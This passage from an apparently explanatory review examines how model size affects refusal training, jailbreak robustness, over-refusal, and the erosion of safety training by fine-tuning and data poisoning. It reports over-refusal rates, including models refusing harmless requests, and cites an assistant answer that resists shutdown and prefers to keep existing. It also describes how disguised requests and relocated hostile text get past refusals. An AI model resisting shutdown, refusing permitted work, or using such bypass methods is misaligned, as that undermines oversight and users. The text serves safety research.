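If the unexplained part shrinks to a hundredth of its size, the limit shrinks to a tenth. In the worked example, a network with four slots can learn all three features of the common task. That task then produces no further updates, so nothing erases what the fourth slot learns about the rare task.

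Huang and colleagues tested this directly with an injection experiment. They withheld the rarest task for a fixed number of steps, then put all the missing examples into one batch (the group of examples used for a single update), so the task's overall frequency stayed the same whatever the gap. With the longest gap, 1,280 steps, nearly 400 of the 512 examples in that batch had to come from the rare task.

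Narrow networks learned something from each batch containing rare examples but lost it before the next, while wide networks kept part of it and added to it. Longer gaps between these batches hurt networks of every width, but narrow ones far more. Since the number of rare examples was the same, the difference must have come from how well the networks retained what they learned from them.

### Language models with planted tasks

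Huang and colleagues then ran a similar test on real language models. They used the design and training text of OLMo, an open language model, to train five models from scratch, with nominal sizes of 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters. All five count as small here.

The training text included two artificial tasks. Both used the same 100 randomly chosen words or word pieces, each with a hidden number from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, the model sees two of these and must give one label word if the first has the smaller number and another if it does not. In the addition task, it must give the word whose number is the sum of the two, mod 100. Each task has 10,000 possible questions, and half of them never appeared in training. A model could answer the unseen questions only by working out the hidden numbers, or at least their order, from the other half.

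The planted examples ranged in frequency from roughly a thousand per batch to one every ten batches. Larger models learned the tasks at lower frequencies than smaller ones could, and did better on questions withheld from training. In the addition task, only the larger models grokked, and only when the examples were frequent enough.

The effect of model size depended on how often comparison examples appeared in training. With roughly 10 to 100 in each batch, models of all sizes improved at the task as their general language ability improved, and the larger ones improved faster. With one per batch, the smaller models stopped improving one after another, each at a different level of error, while the larger ones continued to improve. At that rate, each training question appears about ten times over 50,000 batches.

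The smallest models had enough room for the comparison task. Storing the order of 100 words takes about 525 bits, and storing the answers to all 5,000 training questions takes at most 5,000 bits. The model called "4 million" has about 7 million parameters, so at 3.6 bits each it could store about 25 million bits. But the comparison runs used up to 210 billion tokens of text. At 2.7 bits per token, that text contains over 20,000 times as much information as the model can hold, and learning nearly any of it would reduce the average error more than learning the comparison task would.

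There is also good evidence that a model that succeeded had learned the rule. Huang and colleagues found a single direction in its internal signals that encoded the order of the words. When they replaced one word's position along this direction with another's, the model's answer changed as the rule predicts in 96% of cases. A model relying on memorized pairs would not behave this way.

The evidence for interference is weaker in the language models. As in the simple networks, grouping the comparison examples in bursts made learning worse when the gaps between bursts were long. Huang and colleagues also measured, on a scale from −1 to 1, how closely the updates from ordinary text pointed in the direction that would improve the comparison task. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the average was almost exactly zero, so ordinary text hardly affected the task. In the 20-million-parameter model,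 it was 0.10 and varied widely from batch to batch, which shows that the two kinds of update interfere with each other in the smaller model. However, the positive average means that ordinary text tended to help the task, so this is not direct evidence of erasure.

The study covers two artificial tasks and models no larger than 4 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues do not claim that it fully explains why larger models do better.

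### Why limited capacity need not select the intended rule

Limited capacity pushes a model trained on mixed data towards patterns, but mainly frequent and simple ones. A rule that rarely affects the model's predictions gets no preference, even if it matters greatly to the developer.

In the earlier example, a model refuses any request that names a weapon. Suppose 95% of the harmful requests in its training data name one, and the rest describe a weapon without using the word. That rule handles the 95%. To handle the rest, the model would have to learn what a request would enable someone to do, which is much harder and helps with only 5% of the requests. A model with limited capacity will probably learn only the simple rule. A larger model is more likely to learn both, but it still might not.

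Huang and colleagues also see memory as helping a model generalize, contrary to the argument that limited capacity does. In their account, a model that meets a rare task first retains traces of particular examples, which is close to memorizing them, and forms the rule as these traces accumulate. A model that forgets the traces quickly never forms the rule. This agrees with Feldman's argument about rare cases and extends it to rules, since here memory helps a model answer questions it has never seen.

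### How abstract the learned patterns are

Two models can give the same answer for different reasons, one because the wording is familiar and the other because it has learned the underlying idea. *Influence functions* are a way to investigate this. They estimate how much each training passage contributed to an answer, without retraining the model:

influence of passage z on answer q ≈ g_q · H⁻¹ · g_z

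Here g_z is the change in the weights that would make the passage more likely, and g_q is the change that would make the answer more likely. Influence is high when the two changes point the same way. H describes how strongly the rest of the training data constrains the weights in each direction, so H⁻¹ emphasizes directions in which the weights change easily.

The best-known comparison of model sizes is *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023), which covers models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. In one of the answers it examines, an AI assistant does not consent to being shut down and says it would prefer to continue existing. For the smallest model, the 20 most influential training passages all shared short strings of words with this answer but had little to do with its meaning. One was about an Israeli government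 that, according to the writer, had no right to "continue existing". For the largest model, the top passages included a scene from a novel about the computer Hal and a story about a man close to death in a desert.

Other examples showed the same difference. For a word problem about a girl selling clips, the smallest model drew on a legal case about clips in an elevator, while the largest drew on passages that worked through similar calculations. When the researchers translated two of the questions into Korean and Turkish, the English passages that had mattered most lost nearly all their influence in the smallest model, but kept more of it as model size increased.

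The difference did not appear for simple facts, such as which index measures inflation, or for famous quotations. In these cases, influential passages at every model size often contained the answer or the quotation itself. Grosse and colleagues chose their examples by hand and searched only part of the training text. Their method also estimates the effect of a very small change to a finished model, so it may miss how a rule first formed.

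Later work supports a more moderate version of the finding. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied the method to models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Passages that influenced either model's answer to one slope question tended to influence its answers to slope questions with different numbers, and many showed how to do the calculation. The answers themselves almost never appeared in the 500 most influential passages. A 7-billion-parameter model can therefore rely on general methods, at least for school mathematics.

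The top 500 passages contained the answer to 55% of factual questions for the 7-billion-parameter model and 30% for the larger one. This might mean that the larger model relied less on passages that state the fact directly, but only 16 of the 40 questions were the same for both models. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) reports what looks like the opposite trend, with influential passages more likely to state the relevant fact as models improve.

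Even very small models can learn from structure. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied how models with 67 million parameters learn 15 points of English grammar. For each point, they set aside the sentences that directly show it and took the 60,000 most influential of the rest. These sentences met the structural conditions for the point at a median of 4.7 times the rate of random sentences, but their vocabulary was only 15 to 33% more similar to that of the test sentences. For example, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" helped models choose between "themselves" and "itself" in a more complicated sentence.

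Dai and colleagues confirmed this by retraining. Removing the influential sentences reduced accuracy by a median of about 12 percentage points more than removing a matched random set. This is stronger evidence than a list of influential passages, but they tested only one size of model.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens, using a larger model design for the larger amounts. As scale increased, the models' use of words like "himself" drew less on direct examples and more on related structures, which fits the earlier finding. The comparison does not separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of text, and each model was trained only once. The method was also unreliable for some questions. Up to 86% of the ten passages it ranked highest directly showed the grammatical point in one case, but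 no more than 30% did in another.

The strongest evidence against a large difference between sizes comes from *Small-to-Large Generalization*, in which Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained language models of several sizes on ten data sets. The data sets that gave a 760-million-parameter model a low loss on a test mostly did the same for a 57-million-parameter model, even on tests where the small model's answers were no better than guesses. With 40 million parameters, the match was weaker on two question-answering tests. This shows that the same text helps both sizes, but they could still learn different things from it.

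A pattern's frequency may matter as much as its abstractness, which could reconcile these findings. Basic grammar is abstract, but every page of text contains it, so even a tiny model learns it. Parody, or a character's wish to survive, is much rarer and takes many forms, so a small model might rely on shared wording instead. None of these studies tested this explanation.

### What this suggests for safety examples

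Applying these results to safety training is an inference, because Huang and colleagues did not train models to refuse requests and the influence studies did not compare how refusals form. Safety examples are a small part of a model's training, and they vary widely. A harmful request might seek a poison, a forged document or a stranger's address, and such requests have little wording in common.

A small model may have more trouble with safety examples because of what it failed to learn earlier. Tan and colleagues' addition experiment suggests that fine-tuning works most easily with distinctions a model already makes. If a small model never learned to distinguish a question about how a fraud works from a request for help in committing one, the safety examples would have to teach it that too. If they didn't, the model would probably rely on the wording of the request.

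Fine-tuning also makes safety examples much more frequent than they were in pre-training, which should help small models most. In the planted-task experiment, when examples were common, size mainly affected how fast models learned. Huang and colleagues suggest that raising a task's frequency may be more efficient than enlarging the model. Developers of a small model could therefore include many examples of each unusual kind of harm. For kinds of harm they hadn't thought of, the model would still need the more general rule.

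The timing of the examples may also matter. If a rare kind of request appears in only one block of the fine-tuning data, later updates for other tasks could erase what the model learned from those examples. Spreading them evenly through the data would take almost no extra effort and would probably help small models more than large ones.

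## How well safety training carries over to new cases

Safety training pairs harmful requests with refusals and usually also includes harmless requests with helpful answers. The model might learn a rule about harm, memorize the examples and refuse only close matches, or rely on a surface cue such as alarming words.

Two kinds of new request help tell these apart. One is a *jailbreak*, a request designed to get around a model's safety training, often by disguising what it asks for. The other is a harmless request that resembles a harmful one, and refusing it is called *over-refusal*. For example, a model that reacts to the word "kill" may refuse to answer "How do I kill a Python process?", which asks how to stop a computer program.

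| What the model learned | Harmful request in disguise | Harmless request with alarming words |
|---|---|---|
| A rule about harm | refuses | answers |
| A store of examples | answers | answers |
| A surface cue | answers | refuses |

If limited capacity forces a small model to learn the general rule about harm, the model should resist jailbreaks better than a large one and refuse harmless requests no more often. If limited capacity instead leads it to rely on a superficial cue, it should do worse than the large model on both tests. Jailbreak results alone cannot show whether a model relies on a cue or on memorized examples, and real models probably combine both with the rule.

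### What models learn from refusals

Two findings from 2024 suggested that refusal is fairly shallow. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues argued that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's replies. Andy Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in a chat model's internal signals largely controlled whether it refused. Later evidence, cited by Pal (2026) in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, complicates the second finding by suggesting that safety behavior uses several independent directions.

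The opening words of a refusal can also affect which requests a model learns to refuse. Refusals in safety data typically begin with a stock statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", followed by a reason. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) separated the statement from the reason by fine-tuning four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples, varying only the wording of the refusals.

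When the refusals contained both a stock statement and a reason, Llama 3.1 8B fully answered 39% of a standard set of harmless questions that sound harmful. It answered 71% when they contained only the reason, and 80% when the reason named the requested act. On two sets of plainly harmful requests, it complied with 2% to 6% in all three versions. The stock statement therefore made the model refuse many more harmless questions with little gain in safety.

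Kim and Kim think this happened because the same opening followed every harmful request, so the model could learn to produce it in response to anything those requests had in common. They examined which words in the harmless questions most affected the model's replies. After training with the stock statement, the most influential words were alarming in 61% of cases and uninformative in 30%. After training on reasons alone, they carried the meaning of the question in 99% of cases.

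In another test, the researchers added the stock statement only to refusals of training requests that contained a chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the model fully answered 72% of harmless "shoot" questions, down from 88%, while its answers to harmless "drug" questions did not change. The effect was not always this specific, since full answers to questions containing "money" fell whichever word the researchers chose. Even opening the safety examples with "Thank you for asking!" lowered full answers from 71% to 44%. Repeating a phrase seems to cause much of the drop, even when the phrase has nothing to do with refusal.

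A model that has learned a coarse cue can also appear to have learned a general rule if researchers test it only on harmful requests. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports an experiment in which Qwen3-8B learned to refuse harmful political requests. Its refusal rate on such requests rose from 9% to 85%, and its rate of unsafe answers to other kinds of harmful request fell from 26% to 0.1%. But its refusal rate on harmless requests also rose, from 2% to 74%, so the model had become reluctant to answer requests that merely sounded dangerous.

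### Attacks on classifiers of many sizes

A large model may resist attacks better simply because its developers gave it more safety training. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, mostly avoided this problem by giving models of different sizes the same further training themselves. They turned Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters into classifiers, which sort texts into two groups instead of writing replies. The smallest would have been useless as a chat model, but even it identified spam with 98% accuracy, so the researchers could compare sizes across a 1,500-fold range.

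Howe and colleagues trained each model on 20,000 examples of one of six tasks, which included spotting spam, telling positive film reviews from negative ones, and judging which of two replies was less harmful. They then used automated attacks that added hostile text to the inputs and measured the attack success rate, which here is the share of correctly classified inputs that the model got wrong after the attack.

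Before any training against attacks, larger models resisted attacks better on some tasks but not others. On film reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On a task comparing the lengths of two words, size made no difference. Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters gave similarly mixed results.

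The researchers then trained the classifiers on attacked examples, a method called *adversarial training*. In each round, they attacked the current model to produce 200 new examples, added these to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and the clean data. On several tasks, five rounds cut attack success from above 90% to below 20%. With more rounds, attack success fell below 5% for models of every size.

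Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness but more computing power. For example, if a model with ten times the parameters needs ten times the computing power per round and reaches the target in a third as many rounds, it uses a third as many examples but more than three times the computing power. A developer short of examples would prefer the larger model, and one short of computing power might prefer the smaller.

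If limited capacity helped a model find what the attacks had in common, small models should have needed fewer examples than large ones. However, part of the large models' advantage came from starting ahead. Howe and colleagues found that models of different sizes benefited in proportion, so the large models kept their lead but did not extend it.

### When the attack changes

Adversarial training is much more useful if it also protects against attacks the model has not seen. In one test by Howe and colleagues, models of all sizes that were trained against a strong attack also resisted a different, weaker one. The better a model had learned to resist the first attack, the better it resisted the second, and size gave no further advantage.

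Small models improved more than larger ones when they were trained against a weak attack and tested against a strong one. The strong attack's success rate against small models fell from above 95% to below 75%. Howe and colleagues suspect that simple methods were enough for a small model to improve on near-total failure. Larger models started with a lower attack success rate, and improving further probably required more sophisticated methods that the weak attack couldn't teach them. This is the study's best result for small models, but they had more room to improve, so it doesn't mean that they ended up safer.

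The clearest test of generalization changed where the hostile text appeared. During training, it always came at the end of the input. When the researchers moved it to 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their protection. Smaller ones improved more slowly as training continued, and some stopped improving. When the researchers moved it to the beginning, no model reliably kept its protection. Large models had learned something broader than "ignore odd text at the end", but they had not learned to ignore hostile text wherever it appears. This last test was expensive, and the researchers ran it only once for each model.

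In experiments by Howe and colleagues, when the defender doubled the compute used for adversarial training on a model of a given size, the attacker could keep succeeding 2% of the time by using less than twice as much compute as before. Larger models were harder to attack for a given amount of training. Howe and colleagues calculate that defense could eventually require less compute than attack if this trend continued, but that extrapolates well beyond the models they tested.

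These results come mainly from classifiers, which only choose between two labels. Howe and colleagues also attacked the chat versions of Qwen2.5, whose resistance rose steadily with size. They attribute this to Alibaba's safety training of the chat models, since larger models learn more from each example. Even before any attack, the half-billion-parameter model refused only 56% of harmful requests, compared with 98% for the 14-billion-parameter model.

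### The same safety training at three sizes

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a controlled comparison of refusals across model sizes. The researchers gave the same safety training to models with 150 million, 300 million and 1 billion parameters, all pre-trained on the same kind of data. They made twelve versions of each size by combining three pre-training runs with four orderings of the later training examples. They then collected 20 replies from each version to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, and a separate AI model judged whether each reply was a refusal.

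| Parameters | Average share of replies that did not refuse | Prompts always refused | Prompts never refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 78.4% | 0.0% | 15.4% |
| 300 million | 70.3% | 0.7% | 13.4% |
| 1 billion | 49.1% | 11.6% | 8.5% |

The smallest model refused least often. This is strong evidence against the idea that limited capacity makes refusals more general, particularly because that model may have been short of capacity. Its training after pre-training used about 866,000 examples, including 110,800 about safety. If the examples averaged 200 tokens each, at 2.7 bits per token, they would hold about 470 million bits. The model's 150 million parameters can store about 540 million bits at 3.6 bits each, and pre-training had already used much of that.

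The rates are less reliable than their order across model sizes. Human reviewers disagreed with the judge on many of the replies it counted as successful attacks, and correcting for this lowers the rate for the 1-billion-parameter models to about 26%. Chang and colleagues do not give corrected rates for the two smaller sizes. A reply that doesn't refuse may also contain nothing dangerous, especially if it comes from a model with 150 million parameters. The smaller models were probably also pre-trained on less text, so size may not be the only difference.

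Chang and colleagues mainly studied how much chance affects which jailbreaks work. They trained 150 models with 1 billion parameters each, using 25 mixtures of pre-training data, and compared them prompt by prompt. Two models from the same pre-training run, which differed only in the order of their later training examples, failed on nearly the same prompts (a correlation of 0.984). For models from separate runs on the same data, the correlation was 0.811. Changing the data as well lowered it only to 0.779.

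These models' failures depended more on chance events in pre-training than they should have if safety training had taught them all the same rule about harm. Safety training more likely builds on whatever distinctions a model has already learned, which vary from run to run. This agrees with the suggestion that small models struggle with safety examples partly because of what they failed to learn earlier.

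Chance also affects how often a model fails. At 1 billion parameters, differences in the pre-training run and the order of later examples together gave the uncorrected failure rate a standard deviation of about 3.4 percentage points. A five-point difference between two single models could therefore easily be luck, but the 29-point gap between the smallest and largest models in the table is too large to put down to chance.

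### Comparisons of released models

Most comparisons use models that companies have already released, and their results conflict. The largest comparison is in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026), which tested 32 open models from 13 families, with 3 to 235 billion parameters. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* scored each model by taking its worst result across several attack settings on each of five data sets, then averaging the five. It found no general relationship between size and safety. Larger models were safer than smaller ones in Google's Gemma family, but less safe in the GPT-OSS, Qwen and Llama families and in a group of models that DeepSeek had made by distillation. The safest model was GPT-OSS-20B, ahead of the GPT-OSS version with about 120 billion parameters.

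Pal found the opposite trend in two of these families. The study tested twelve models, first with 400 plainly harmful requests and then with the same requests disguised with published jailbreaks.

| Model | Plain requests: attack success | Disguised requests: attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 11.8% | 70.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 8.8% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 1.8% | 12.6% |
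| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 16.0% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 10.6% | 53.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 3.4% | 17.4% |

In the table, the small models' refusals appear to carry over much less well to disguised requests, mostly because these models also failed more often on plain requests. Comparing odds (the chance of failure divided by the chance of success) takes that difference into account. Disguise multiplied the smallest Qwen model's odds of failing by about 18 and the largest one's by about 8. Even if it had multiplied the largest model's odds by 18, that model would have failed on only about 25% of disguised requests.

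Disguising a request raised the odds of compliance by a factor of 6 to 18 across all twelve models. The average increase was slightly larger for small models, but Pal shows that modest errors by the AI judge could account for nearly all of this difference. On this measure, safety training carries over to disguised requests about equally badly at every size, though small models have weaker refusals to begin with.

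Pal ran the small and large models differently, which weakens the comparison between them. Models below 8 billion parameters ran on a local computer with their weights compressed to 4 bits each, while larger ones ran on companies' servers. Compression might weaken refusals, and the servers may have used different settings. Comparisons among the local models avoid this problem, and the larger models still resisted attacks better. Attack success was about 20 points lower for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model than for the smallest one, and 12 points lower for the larger Llama 3.2 model than for the smaller.

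Incoherent replies may also inflate the attack success rates, because a judge may count a confused reply as harmful if it contains fragments of an answer. For the half-billion-parameter Qwen model, 31% of replies to the disguised requests were neither clear refusals nor clear answers. As a strict check, Pal subtracted all such replies from the attack success rates. Five of the six small models then averaged about 40%, compared with about 16% for the large ones. The sixth, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, fell to 16%.

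Some smaller surveys report even sharper differences. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues, 2026) tested models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on 94 hostile prompts. The attacks succeeded 63% of the time against the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and 71% against the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3, but never against the 4-billion-parameter version of either.

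The zeros are suspicious because Jaiswal and colleagues counted empty replies as safe, and several models often returned nothing. In their second test, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model completed no replies. Attacks in that test succeeded in 36 of 52 completed runs against the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and in 7 of 42 against the 1-billion-parameter version. The first test had ranked these two Llama models in the opposite order.

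*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) compared seven models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Larger models tended to fail less often (a rank correlation of −0.64), but with only seven models this could be chance. The models' ranking could also change with the method of judging replies. Under a simple check for standard refusal phrases, Llama 3.1 8B had the highest attack success rate of the seven, at 41%. When an AI model judged the content instead, Llama's rate was 18%, the second lowest. Many of the supposed successes were refusals that the simple check had missed because they contained a curly apostrophe.

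### Size and training effort

Differences in training effort could make size appear to improve or reduce safety even if it had no effect. A company might give its largest model ten times as many safety examples as its smallest, which would make the largest look safer. If another company trained its largest model hardest on reasoning and coding, and this weakened the model's refusals, size would seem to make models less safe. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the data, methods and effort behind their 32 models are not comparable.

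Release dates add to the problem. In the same study, the attack success rate of a 14-billion-parameter Mistral model from December 2025 was 40% lower than that of a 7-billion-parameter one from September 2023. A chart of safety against size would make the effect of two years of changes in training look like an effect of size. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that refusal behavior was more consistent within model families than between them, even across several generations and sizes. Its explanation is that a developer's approach to safety training matters more than scale alone.

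Pre-training data can affect how often a model fails even when safety training is identical. Chang and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models on 25 different data mixtures, and the models' average failure rates ranged from about 25% to 35% after correction for the judge's errors.

Some of the disagreement may also come from the range of model sizes tested. Most of the studies that found little or no effect of size included no models below 3 billion parameters. Pal also cites HarmBench, a standard set of attack tests that found no size effect within model families from 7 to 70 billion parameters. The differences are clearest when the comparison includes models of 2 billion parameters or fewer. Models that small may have trouble understanding disguised requests. Among larger models, the developer's choices probably matter more than the number of parameters.

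### Do small models refuse more harmless requests?

Studies of released models do not consistently find that small models refuse harmless requests more often than large ones, the pattern expected if small models relied on alarming words. *FalseReject* (2025) compared Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion, and found no steady relationship between size and over-refusal in either family. The 1-billion Llama model complied with 78% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, while the 405-billion one complied with 56%. *aiXamine* (2025) found that larger models did better in the same two families, with Llama 3.2 3B ahead of the 1B version and Qwen2.5 14B ahead of the 7B version.

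Related measures give little reason to expect a strong trend with model size. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) measured how much safety training increased refusals on questions about culture. Model size did not predict this increase across 17 models (rank correlation 0.17, well within chance). *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) found that parameter count had no effect on how often models refused politically sensitive content.

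Kim and Kim trained models of different sizes on the same safety examples, which allows a better comparison. The table shows the share of harmless but alarming-sounding requests that each model refused, fully or partly.

| Model | Trained on stock statement only | Trained on statement and reason | Trained on reason only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 54% | 60% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 60% | 48% | 29% |
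| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 60% | 52% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 43% | 51% | 24% |

The larger model did better in five of the six comparisons, though once by only one point. Removing the stock statement and keeping the reason helped much more consistently than using a larger model did, cutting over-refusal by 19 to 27 points in every model. Even a model with 70 billion parameters learned a coarse cue when its training examples encouraged one.

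Chance could explain several of the differences between small and large models. The twelve 1-billion-parameter models that Chang and colleagues trained on the same data refused between 26% and 43% of harmless prompts, and most of the variation came from the pre-training run. A comparison between one small model and one large model could easily come out either way, which may be why the results in *FalseReject* and *aiXamine* disagree.

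Very small models therefore comply more often with disguised harmful requests, but there is only weak evidence that they also refuse more harmless ones. This doesn't fit either prediction well. If they had learned the right rule, they should have resisted jailbreaks better, and if they had mainly learned a coarser cue, over-refusal should have risen more clearly. Their refusals seem weaker in general, which would also explain why they comply more often with plainly harmful requests.

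Some of the most capable models often refuse harmless instructions. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models on instructions for a robot that assists patients. Such over-refusal was rare overall, but Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% of harmless instructions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 25.9%, more than other Claude models did. Across the 72 models, the rate of over-refusal was unrelated to how often a model carried out harmful instructions.

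Developers can also rely less on refusals. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI moved from the refusal training it used for o3 to a method for GPT-5 Thinking that focuses on whether the model's answer is safe. The model can then give a partial or cautious answer instead of refusing. This may make alarming words a less useful shortcut, but the model must also judge which parts of an answer would be dangerous, which is probably harder for a small model.

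## How easily further training undoes safety training

A model that resists jailbreaks can still lose its refusals in further training, because training changes the parameters that produce them. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, which had refused to explain how to rob a bank. Neither copy's training examples suggested that robbing banks was acceptable. After training on 1,600 ordinary instructions with helpful answers, one copy responded to the bank robbery request with the start of a plan. The other, trained on 1,600 math word problems, still refused.

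This fragility matters most for small open models, because users adapt them to new tasks and languages and the original developer has no chance to test the results. Adapting one takes little equipment. In the experiments for *Lost in Refusal* (2026), fine-tuning a small model on 1,800 examples took about 78 minutes on a laptop.

### Why a small safety set might be easy to disturb

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that further training easily undoes safety training because a model gets far less safety training than pre-training. They treat the model as a program that compresses two data sets, a very large one from pre-training and a small one from safety training. Later fine-tuning adds a third set, which disturbs the other two. They call a model's tendency to return to its pre-trained behavior *elasticity*, and its quick return after a little contrary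 training *rebound*.

In Ji and colleagues' theory, each data set forms a branching tree. Every token is a 0 or a 1, so each text follows a path through the tree, and each branch has a probability. A model captures only the top layers of the tree. They assume that a larger model captures more layers and that the probabilities at the ends of the paths follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few paths are much more common than the rest. They call the second assumption the theory's main limitation.

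Their theorem covers a disturbance much smaller than the safety set:

change for the safety set ≈ c × (size of pre-training set ÷ size of safety set) × change for the pre-training set

Each change is in the average code length per token, and c is a constant that depends on the Pareto distribution. Suppose c is 1, the pre-training set is 1,000 times as large as the safety set, and fine-tuning adds 0.001 bits per token to the code for pre-training text. The same fine-tuning then adds 1 bit per token to the code for the safety examples. Each extra bit halves a token's probability, so a ten-token refusal becomes about a thousand times less likely. The probability of ten tokens of ordinary text falls by less than 1%. The model would write as fluently as before but would hardly ever give that refusal.

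Real ratios of pre-training data to safety-training data can be far larger. A model pre-trained on 15 trillion tokens and safety-trained on 10,000 examples of 200 tokens each has a ratio of 7.5 million to 1.

The theorem is less conclusive than the example suggests. It describes a model trained on all three data sets together, whereas fine-tuning normally uses only the new data. Ji and colleagues also define compression as a constant minus the code length, and they prove that it rises. A rise means the code gets shorter, which is an improvement, but they interpret it as a loss. The theorem supports the idea that the smaller data set is more sensitive, but the evidence that safety gets worse has to come from experiments.

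The formula doesn't include the number of parameters either, so the theorem predicts that larger models rebound more only if they also have more pre-training data for each safety example.

### Rebound in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models

Ji and colleagues first tested whether it is easier to return a model to an earlier stage of training than to move it to a later one. They fine-tuned three Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and saved a copy of each at three stages. They then trained earlier copies on replies from later ones (forwards) and later copies on replies from earlier ones (backwards). Training backwards gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, which covered general instructions, truthful answers and safety data.

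Many of the differences were small. In one comparison on safety data, the loss for Llama 2 13B was 0.242 backwards and 0.244 forwards. Replies from the earlier copies may also have been easier to predict, which would lower the loss without any tendency to return to pre-training. The larger Llama 2 model did not clearly resist more than the smaller one, since its gap between the two directions was wider in only four of nine comparisons.

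In the second experiment, the researchers trained copies of Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe examples, then on varying amounts of unsafe data. The copies with more safety training started out safer, but they deteriorated faster and ended up less safe than the copies with less. After the initial drop, the decline slowed. The same happened when the researchers trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones.

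Rebound increased with size in Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. Behavior worsened faster at first in larger models, and changed more slowly afterwards, than in smaller ones. Rebound also increased with the amount of pre-training in copies of the small open model TinyLlama saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens.

If this holds generally, small models keep their safety training longer when further trained against it. But the evidence on size comes from three models in one early Qwen family. Ji and colleagues also found rebound in a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, but did not compare its strength with the rebound in the smaller models. They leave measuring how rebound changes with size to later work.

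Larger models may also learn more from each example. When Ji and colleagues reversed the film-review experiment, teaching the models negative reviews first and positive ones second, the larger models again changed faster. Either elasticity or faster learning in general would explain this result.

### Narrow refusals and the amount of safety data

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, explain rebound by how varied a model's replies are. In the simplest version of their theory, the pull on a safety-trained model at each token is proportional to:

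−p × (narrowness of safe replies) + (1 − p) × (narrowness of unsafe replies)

Here p is the probability that the reply will be safe. A negative total pulls the model away from safe replies. Narrowness is the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible next tokens. It is 1 if the model always uses the same token and 0.1 if it chooses among ten equally likely ones.

Suppose a model replies safely 90% of the time, and its unsafe replies can begin in ten equally likely ways. If every safe reply begins with the same word, the total is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89. If safe replies can also begin in ten equally likely ways, the total is −0.08, and the pull is about one-eleventh as strong. In experiments by Huang, Chen and Dong, rebound was indeed stronger after training on less varied data. In Kim and Kim's study, stock refusals made models refuse too many harmless requests. They might therefore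 also make refusals easier to undo.

This theory doesn't cover model size either, but it could explain the Qwen result in another way. A larger model may learn a stock refusal more completely, which would make its safe replies less varied and its rebound stronger. If so, more varied refusals should especially help large models, though nobody has tested this.

More safety data does not always make a model more fragile. *LoX* (2025) reports on models that were given 22,500 to 65,600 safety examples and then trained on harmless math problems. Afterwards, attacks succeeded 33% of the time against the model with the fewest safety examples and 15% of the time against the one with the most. Ji and colleagues used fewer safety examples and then trained on data that directly contradicted them, and either difference could explain why the results disagree. A developer who expects users to fine-tune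 a model for ordinary tasks still has good reason to give it more safety training.

### Contrary training at more sizes

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, tested the effect of size much more broadly by fine-tuning 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on data in which at most 2% of the examples were harmful. Larger models generally picked up the harmful behavior faster, which fits the Qwen result, but the Gemma 2 series showed the opposite trend.

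For harmful requests, Bowen and colleagues used a score that depends on whether the model refuses and on how specific and convincing its reply is. A small model can therefore score as less harmful because its answers are poor. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found this when they separated the parts of the score for two Qwen3 models. Both models had received only pre-training before the researchers trained them on harmful data. The 0.6-billion-parameter model averaged 0.76 for harmfulness and the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 0.84. They refused about equally often, at 12% and 10%, but the smaller model's answers were less specific and less convincing.

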